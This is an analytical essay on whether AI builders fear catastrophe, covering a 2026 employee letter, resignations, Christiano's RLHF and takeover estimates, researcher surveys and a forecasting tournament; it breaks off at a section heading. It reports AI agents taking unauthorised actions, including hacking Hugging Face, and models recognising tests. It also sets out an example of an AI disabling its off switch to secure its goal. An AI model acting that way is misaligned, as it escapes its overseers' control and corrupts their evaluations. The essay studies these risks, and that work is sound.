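In the spring of 2023, Yann LeCun called it a "simple fact" that the people who are terrified of human-level AI are rarely the people who build AI models. If he was right, that would be somewhat reassuring, because staff at the leading companies choose today's training methods and work with models the public hasn't seen, so they know things that most of the prize-winning pioneers don't. Andrew Barto, for example, has to judge the companies' testing from outside.

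LeCun's claim, read literally, is that people who are terrified of AI are rarely the people who build AI models. That could be true even if every builder were terrified. If a million people were terrified of AI, including all 10,000 researchers at the leading companies, only 1% of the terrified people would be builders. The reassuring claim is the converse, that people who build AI models are rarely terrified.

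### What the builders have signed

The first evidence against this came within weeks, when Bengio and many others signed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Time reported that many of the top signatories held powerful positions at AI companies, whereas the earlier letter for a six-month pause had lacked support from the people at the top. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. But the statement was a single sentence that gave no probability or date, and the models they knew are long obsolete.

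In July 2026, shortly after the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of the leading companies published a more specific letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" of AI advancing faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. By September more than 1,300 people had signed, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

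Several of them direct capabilities research. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and Shengjia Zhao is chief scientist of Meta AI, part of the company LeCun recently left. Zhao wrote that the leading labs are very close to building AI that can surpass the best people on almost every metric of intelligence.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of names on 28 July, and it includes at least five people at OpenAI whose job titles mention pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of text. One of them, David Clyde, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wishes they were harder. So some builders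 are frightened, and some of the people in charge of building are at least worried enough to sign.

We can't infer how worried someone is from their signature, though. The blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the wording made the letter easy to sign. The signatories ask for preparations for a slowdown without asking for one now, and they avoid saying how bad the worst outcome could be. Someone could sign whether they put the risk of extinction at 0.5% or 50%.

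The share of staff who signed is small. Andrew Trask, whose count thezvi quotes, compared the number of signatories with the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI, 1.9% for Google and DeepMind, and 4% overall. The Google figure is unreliable because it seems to divide signatories from all of Google, including Google Cloud, by the staff of DeepMind alone. All of these percentages also mix researchers with recruiters and salespeople. The share of capabilities researchers who signed would be more useful, but it is hard to work out because many signatories give their job only as "Member of Technical Staff", which doesn't show whether they work on capabilities.

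Some of the other 96% presumably disagreed with the letter. Others may have been away, thought it too weak, or disliked signing letters, so it would be a mistake to count the whole group as builders who aren't worried.

### Builders who are less worried

Few capabilities researchers now at these companies seem to have argued in public that the risk is negligible. Much of the disagreement on record comes from people who signed anyway. Danny Sawyer, who works on frontier AI at Google, thinks deliberately pacing development would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvise in a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield, an engineer at Anthropic, doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expects a good outcome but thinks the chance of a catastrophic one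 is high enough to take seriously.

Others worry more about the remedy. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he is deeply wary of how any government might use technology this powerful. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics there, doesn't want the United States to slow down while its competitors carry on. These are sensible points about policy, but they aren't reasons to think AI is safe.

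François Chollet was more hostile when he worked at Google. According to The Decoder, he compared people who predict doom from AI to end-of-the-world cults, and said he sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they expected AI to kill them within 10 to 20 years. He was right to point out that harm, but a belief can cause harm and still be true, so his complaint is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Aidan Gomez of Cohere and LeCun, who was building AI at Meta in 2023, come closer to an argument about the systems themselves. Gomez denies that this summer's runaway models had any inner drive toward autonomy.

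### A resignation and a percentage

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter, and in September he went further by announcing that he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said he was leaving because neither company was acting responsibly. He called their safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but not fake. He thought staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood it but raced ahead because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

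Some of what Coxon said draws on things outsiders can't easily see. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models know when people are testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners later. That is a forecast about an institution. An insider's view of the company's culture helps with it, but so would knowing how other industries have behaved under competition.

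Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger is a safety researcher, so his estimate is little evidence of what builders believe. He is better placed to judge his other claim, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. His extinction estimate also depends on guesses about how soon superintelligence will arrive and whether anyone will stop it.

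His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports. That would be striking, since senior staff usually know more. The signatories include chief scientists and founders, which is consistent with Marks's claim, but thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on recruiting senior people, which would explain the signatories' seniority whether or not Marks was right.

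Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety from the leading companies since 2023. This kind of evidence overrepresents researchers who become more worried, because their resignations may reach 100 million people, while a researcher who becomes less worried stays in the job and gets no coverage.

### The executives

The heads of the companies say similar things. In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the letter. In September he called for a slowdown, and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei has also put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction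 debate breaks containment* (2026). That phrase could cover many outcomes short of extinction.

Meanwhile, the companies have kept building. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, but that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This is consistent with the view of the letter's signatories that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone, but it is also consistent with people not quite believing their own warnings.

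Critics suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. In May, LeCun told people not to listen to AI executives, who have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", as Fortune (2026) reports. He was talking about predictions of mass unemployment, but the point also applies to predictions of superintelligence. Some people called Hubinger's estimate fear marketing when he posted it, weeks before Anthropic expected to sell shares to the public.

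Most of the financial incentives favor continuing the work, although a slowdown could benefit a company that is already ahead. Telling future shareholders that it has no plan for controlling its product probably makes a company's product harder to sell. Employees' salaries and shares depend on the work continuing, which gives them a reason to believe that it is safe. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so greed is a poor explanation of his warning, although he still owns shares in OpenAI.

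### Paul Christiano, who belongs in both groups

All of this assumes that we can tell builders from safety researchers, which can be hard. Paul Christiano, for example, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he has just joined.

RLHF is a way to train a model when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People look at two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices:

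chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the original model to produce answers with high scores.

Christiano developed the method for safety. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they rated highly, and he wanted to find out where this would fail. But a model that does what people want is also a better product. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. When both had 175 billion weights, people preferred the one trained with human feedback about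 85% of the time.

Some people who worry about AI have criticized Christiano for his work on RLHF. Soon after ChatGPT came out, one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only thing that distinguished it from GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He still counts as a builder, whatever his intentions were, because his work at OpenAI put him, by his own guess, among the top 100 people accelerating AI progress, though not the top 10.

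Building systems also seems to have made Christiano a better safety researcher. He has argued that putting ideas into practice teaches you which ones are workable, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky dismisses some safety plans as too complicated because he lacks this experience. Christiano also knew that RLHF could fail because people can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and because a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. The same RLHF project produced knowledge about what aims training gives a system, whether a safety method works, and how to make a model more useful.

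In Toronto, Christiano said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By "takeover" he means that AI systems with their own goals would run things as people do now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He added that for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident.

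He gave more detail a few days later to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. In that case, he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year. If only superintelligent AI could take over, he must think there is a more than 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to a takeover.

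Christiano's work on RLHF is mainly relevant to that second number. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and few people are as qualified to judge. The one-in-three chance depends on how quickly AI can take over AI research. He has some inside knowledge of this from evaluating leading models for the US government, but many engineers at the companies see more of it in their daily work.

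Christiano isn't a wholly independent witness. Amodei was his manager at OpenAI and persuaded him to use real human feedback in the first RLHF project. Jan Leike, who later took over Christiano's team, now works at Anthropic and signed the July letter. When people like these agree, it's partly because they have been discussing the same arguments with each other for years.

### Who works at these companies

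Anthropic's staff signed the letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. If people signed because they knew about unreleased models, we would expect similar rates at companies with similarly powerful models. More likely, worried people choose to work at Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. They may also influence each other once there.

The companies' attitude probably mattered as well. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI helped to shape its wording, so signing it hardly meant defying them. Yet 267 of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's copy of the list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, perhaps because they didn't trust the endorsement to last.

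Some people become more worried after they join an AI company, which their choice of employer can't explain. Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked even him. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote his own code a year ago. Now he gives Claude high-level instructions, and it runs experiments faster than he ever could. He expects this trend to continue, possibly until AI development needs almost no human input.

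This is the most useful kind of testimony from company staff, because they are describing what they have seen. It is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence about whether the resulting systems would turn on people or whether governments would step in first. Cloud is optimistic that a solution exists.

LeCun's claim is therefore wrong about the people who run research at several of the leading companies, unless "terrified" means something much stronger than worried. A list of volunteers can't show whether he is right about the thousands of researchers who work under them. An anonymous survey of a random sample, with separate results for people who do capabilities research, would be far better evidence. The surveys of published machine learning researchers come closer to that, though many respondents have never worked with an unreleased model.

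## What surveys of published researchers show

Reviewers at the main machine learning conferences accept a paper only if they think it adds something new. The researchers who publish there, about 20,000 in a single year, therefore have a decent claim to meet Croce's standard of expertise in machine learning. If that expertise carried over to AI catastrophe, we would expect their survey answers to change little when a question is reworded, and we would expect the most accomplished researchers to see something that the rest miss.

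AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed these authors in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in the group's October 2025 *FAQ*, so the 2023 survey is the latest with available results.

### What 2,778 researchers answered

For the 2023 edition of its survey, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people replied, 15% of those with working email addresses. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. Respondents got $50 for about 16 minutes' work.

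All respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That outcome is very nearly an AI catastrophe in the strict sense.

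| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

The second row is odd because losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than a catastrophe from AI advances in general. Yet the researchers who got the narrower question gave the higher answer, and the same thing happened in 2022. Perhaps the mention of losing control helped them imagine how a catastrophe would happen, and a risk feels more likely when people can imagine it happening.

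The 9% average for an extremely bad outcome is also odd, because it assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists, yet the same respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 14% to 19% without that assumption. A few of them may think, like Sutton, that losing power to machines needn't be bad. But people also tend to give an outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% between it and four others.

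Respondents were no more consistent about timing, which is much closer to their own work. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047. It gave "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply, a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Answers also depended on the form of the question. Researchers who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

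Wording can have much bigger effects than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million after they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believed in a risk of 0.0001% would have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right, but 5% may be what people write when they mean "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out". The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between the last two surveys.

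### More citations, same answer

About 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 59% among those with more than 1,000 citations, 56% among those with more than 10,000, and 48% among those with at least 20 years in their field.

This is awkward for the view that skill in machine learning research brings insight into catastrophe. Disagreement among published researchers also counts against the reply that one good paper already requires all the relevant knowledge, so further success adds nothing. If that were true, people who have written one good paper should roughly agree, but the middle half of the answers to the first direct question spanned 19 percentage points. Citations are a crude measure of research ability, since they also depend on the researcher's age and how fashionable the topic is, but a strong effect should still have shown up.

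Respondents' answers varied more with how much they had thought about the subject than with how often they had been cited. Those who said they had thought at length about how smarter-than-human machines would affect society had a median of 9% on the extinction questions. Those who had thought about it only a little, or hardly at all, had a median of 5%. Thinking about a question presumably improves the answer, but Grace and colleagues point out that people who are already concerned have more reason to think about it.

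### The 85% who didn't reply

If every researcher who ignored the invitation would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the true share who put it at 5% or higher would be about 9% instead of 58%. If they would all have answered 5% or higher, the share would be about 94%. Neither extreme is believable, but we can't determine the true share from the replies alone.

AI Impacts looked up public information about 369 people who had responded to its survey and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among the respondents as among the nonrespondents. This matters because some industry researchers work with unreleased models. But among those who responded, academics and industry researchers had the same median answer to the extinction questions, 5%.

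The organisers' best evidence that worried researchers weren't overrepresented is that respondents who had barely thought about the issue gave the same median answer as respondents overall. Those respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote a cause. The comparison doesn't show whether sceptics stayed away because they disliked the questions.

Earlier polls show how much can depend on who gets the invitation. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a larger poll from 2012 and 2013, in which they asked four groups about the long-run effects of machines that could do most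 human jobs. These are the mean probabilities for an "existential catastrophe":

| Group | Replied | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

The overall mean was 18%, but two thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Without those replies, the mean would be about 7%. This gap could arise even if everyone answered honestly, because people who travel to a conference on artificial general intelligence take the idea seriously and are more likely to reply to an email from their hosts.

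AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of authors at two of the same conferences, which found a median estimate of a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### Dietterich declines

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

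He is right about the question with five outcomes. Suppose a researcher thinks such machines have a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of being extremely bad if they do. Her overall estimate of the risk is 2.5%, but the headline figure would probably be 5%. The three direct questions don't assume the machines will exist, and their medians were no lower, so that assumption can't explain the results by itself.

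It is harder to answer the broader objection that asking about extinction at all suggests it deserves a number, and that a polite respondent may supply one without much thought. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam who later regretted taking part, complained that the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Dietterich doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis, and the survey didn't require them to justify their answers.

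Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. Both are reasonable defences of asking the question, but Dietterich doubts how much the answers are worth. To find out whether the wording creates the worry, the organisers could ask a random half of respondents to describe the most important long-run effects of AI in their own words before showing them any list. If few mentioned extinction, it would be fairer to say that researchers acknowledge the risk when someone suggests it than that they worry about it.

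### Who knows about instrumental convergence?

AI Impacts measured how worried researchers are, but not why. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a much smaller survey by Severin Field, who wanted to know whether sceptics had rejected the arguments for AI risk or had never heard them. He emailed about 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a conference AI Impacts also used. He added about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the project. A year of professional experience was enough to qualify, so some of his "AI experts" wouldn't meet Croce's standard.

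Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. Field found that those who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly and that people overstate catastrophic risks. He calls this the "controllable tool" view. The opposite, "uncontrollable agent" view is that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

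These patterns show which beliefs tend to go together, but they don't mean that respondents split into two camps. Many of Field's respondents must have been somewhere in the middle. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

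Hinton's worry about subgoals can be illustrated with two AI systems, one with the goal of curing malaria and the other with the goal of selling as much garden furniture as possible. Nobody gave either system the goal of surviving. But suppose each has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running, and a 10% chance of being switched off before it finishes. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If it can disable the switch without anyone noticing, that rises to 90%. Both systems therefore have the same reason to disable the switch, despite their unrelated goals. More money and computing power would also help both. The argument applies only to a system that chooses actions for their results, and the incentive disappears if tampering with the switch is likely to get the system shut down sooner.

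Published researchers have mixed views on the conclusion. AI Impacts asked roughly 650 of them how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait for which the median answer was below an even chance.

Researchers can know an idea without knowing its name. Just over half of Field's respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, many more than knew the name for the argument. The same is true of ordinary machine learning. "Empirical risk minimization" means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Most machine learning researchers do roughly this every day, yet 43% of Field's respondents had at most heard the phrase.

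### Does reading about the risk make people worry?

Field's main finding is that the respondents least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried. He suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, much of the dispute among builders might go away once they had all read the research.

Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5% of the variation. Some of the more striking contrasts involve very few people. Only about 25 respondents were familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of these, 15%, or about four people, thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

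Recruitment could produce much of the pattern. In a hypothetical sample of 100 ordinary researchers, 20 know the term and 80 don't, and half of each group thinks the risks are overstated, so knowledge and worry are unrelated. Adding 10 safety researchers, who all know the term and don't think the risks are overstated, lowers the share who think so to 33% among those who know the term and leaves it at 50% among the others. This creates a correlation of −0.15, about two thirds the size of the one Field found. Safety researchers made up about 9% of his respondents, as they do in this example. Recalculating Field's correlation without them would be an easy first check.

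The pattern probably doesn't depend on recruiting from a safety fellowship, because AI Impacts found a similar one without doing so. It's still unclear whether reading persuades people or worried people read more. Someone who can define transubstantiation is more likely than most to believe in it, mainly because Catholics have a reason to learn the word. Reading wasn't enough to persuade Bengio, who had known Russell's argument for years before ChatGPT made him worry.

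Field ran a small experiment on this. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: a passage by Stuart Russell on why AI might not do what we want, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their worry rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed both ratings, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also too little to learn a field.

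A better study would survey a random sample of conference authors on their views and knowledge, then pay them to spend several weeks on a randomly assigned course. One course would cover the strongest arguments for the risk, another the strongest arguments against it, and a third something unrelated. The study would measure everyone's views again at the end and a year later, including those of people who dropped out, since sceptics might quit the first course in irritation. If only the first course changed people's minds, and they could still explain the sceptics' case afterwards, that would support Field's explanation. If the first two courses each moved people towards the side they presented, that would suggest that researchers believe whichever side they have read most recently. Following a fourth group, who took no course, would show whether people usually start reading before they start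 worrying.

### A precise measurement of opinion

With 1,321 answers to the first direct question, the standard error of the mean is only about 0.6 percentage points. AI Impacts therefore has a precise estimate of the respondents' average opinion, but that opinion could still be far from the truth.

When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be more accurate than the individual guesses because high and low guesses largely cancel, but averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. Machine learning researchers have similar training, and few of them have studied how governments behave in a crisis or how companies behave in a race. If that makes them too calm or too alarmed, surveying another 10,000 of them would reduce the standard error without correcting the bias. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack both general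 forecasting skills and expertise in the non-technical factors.

The median is more useful as evidence about the profession. It refutes the idea that only outsiders take extinction seriously, and AI Impacts gives this as one reason for running the survey. But it doesn't show that researchers are terrified. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many of the same people also thought the risk was at least 5%.

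Some of their other answers deserve more weight, because the questions are closer to what they know. AI Impacts summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 57% of respondents said this problem was harder than other problems in AI. Someone who has spent years trying to get neural networks to do what she wants is in a good position to judge how hard that is. Her work gives her no comparable experience with extinction, and we can judge how well she forecasts only from predictions whose outcomes are already known.

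## How builders' forecasts have scored

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it calls the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological risks. The others were *superforecasters*, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts about subjects such as foreign elections and the price of gold, usually no more than a year or two ahead.

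The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom were experts on AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Those figures must be reversed, because a table in the same article shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

### Four months of argument

Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put them in teams, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and asked them to reconsider. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that each side had to deal with the other's arguments. In the fourth, the merged teams read one another's forecasts. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described these stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants wrote over five million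 words explaining their forecasts, and could win money for accuracy and for explanations that their teammates found useful.

The median AI expert initially put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 6% and ended at 3%, while the median superforecaster went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed, but not necessarily because either side persuaded the other. Karger thinks the news at the time may have reassured some experts. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

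The two groups were much closer on how capable AI would become. Given a long list of abilities that would make an AI system "advanced", the experts expected such a system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. They differed far more on how such systems would affect the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters 2% to 3%. According to Hadshar, participants who thought extinction unlikely argued that killing everybody would be extremely hard logistically, that millions of people live in very remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. An expert on neural networks could have no particular insight into these questions.

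The tournament did not require its "AI experts" to be builders. The organisers approached people in academic labs, industry and think tanks who had experience of thinking about AI, and analysts then sorted the applicants by publications and work history. A policy researcher who had never trained a network could qualify. The published results don't show how many of the 30 were builders, so builders' forecasts can't be scored separately. Karger calls the experts a "convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of all the experts, and 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which extinction from AI is a prominent concern. The 3% figure may partly reflect this overlap.

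### How to score a forecast

By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The simplest way to mark a forecast about a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident but wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

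One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, for a Brier score of (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. The superforecasters had given it 2.3%, for a score of about 0.95. Both scores are terrible, though the experts' is slightly better. Had AI failed, the experts would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.0005, so the experts' higher forecast would have barely worsened their score.

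Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she says 10% to look bold, or 50% to look cautious, her expected score is 0.25, which is worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports that language models did much better than most participants had expected on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU uses exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

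| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four. This is evidence that knowing about AI helps in predicting what AI will be able to do, but the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the same improvement in language models lies behind all of them. Anyone who expected that improvement would have done well on the whole set.

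The AI experts may also have done better because they were enthusiastic about their technology, rather than because they understood it. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts were mostly different people from the AI experts. But if people who know a technology well tend to expect it to advance quickly, their forecasts will be more accurate for technologies that happen to do so, as AI did.

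Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one of which assumed that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules did well because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. That limits what the tournament can show, since a set of questions on which predicting "no change" works well is a poor test of who can foresee an upheaval.

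### Were the better forecasters more worried?

The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate participants were neither all worried nor all calm, so their accuracy gives us no reason to trust one view over the other on extinction.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. That may be right, but it applies just as well to the sceptics, who also barely changed their forecasts. A more charitable explanation is that the short-range questions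 were largely about test scores and prices, and two people can agree about those while disagreeing about whether a government would step in before a disaster.

The extinction forecasts can't be checked until 2100, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. The participants who were best at this gave lower estimates of extinction. Among AI experts, the top fifth, which was only five people, had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for the whole group. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters beat the experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and talk to each other a lot. It isn't clear that being good at predicting other people's answers makes someone good at predicting what AI will do.

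Waiting until 2100 would not help much either. If humanity is extinct by then, the experts' forecast will have been more accurate than the superforecasters', but no one will be left to score it. If humanity is still here, the experts' 3% will earn a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% a score of about 0.00001. The superforecasters' lead would be less than a thirtieth of what someone gains by saying 53% instead of 50% about an event that then happens.

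### Twenty-two people look for a crux

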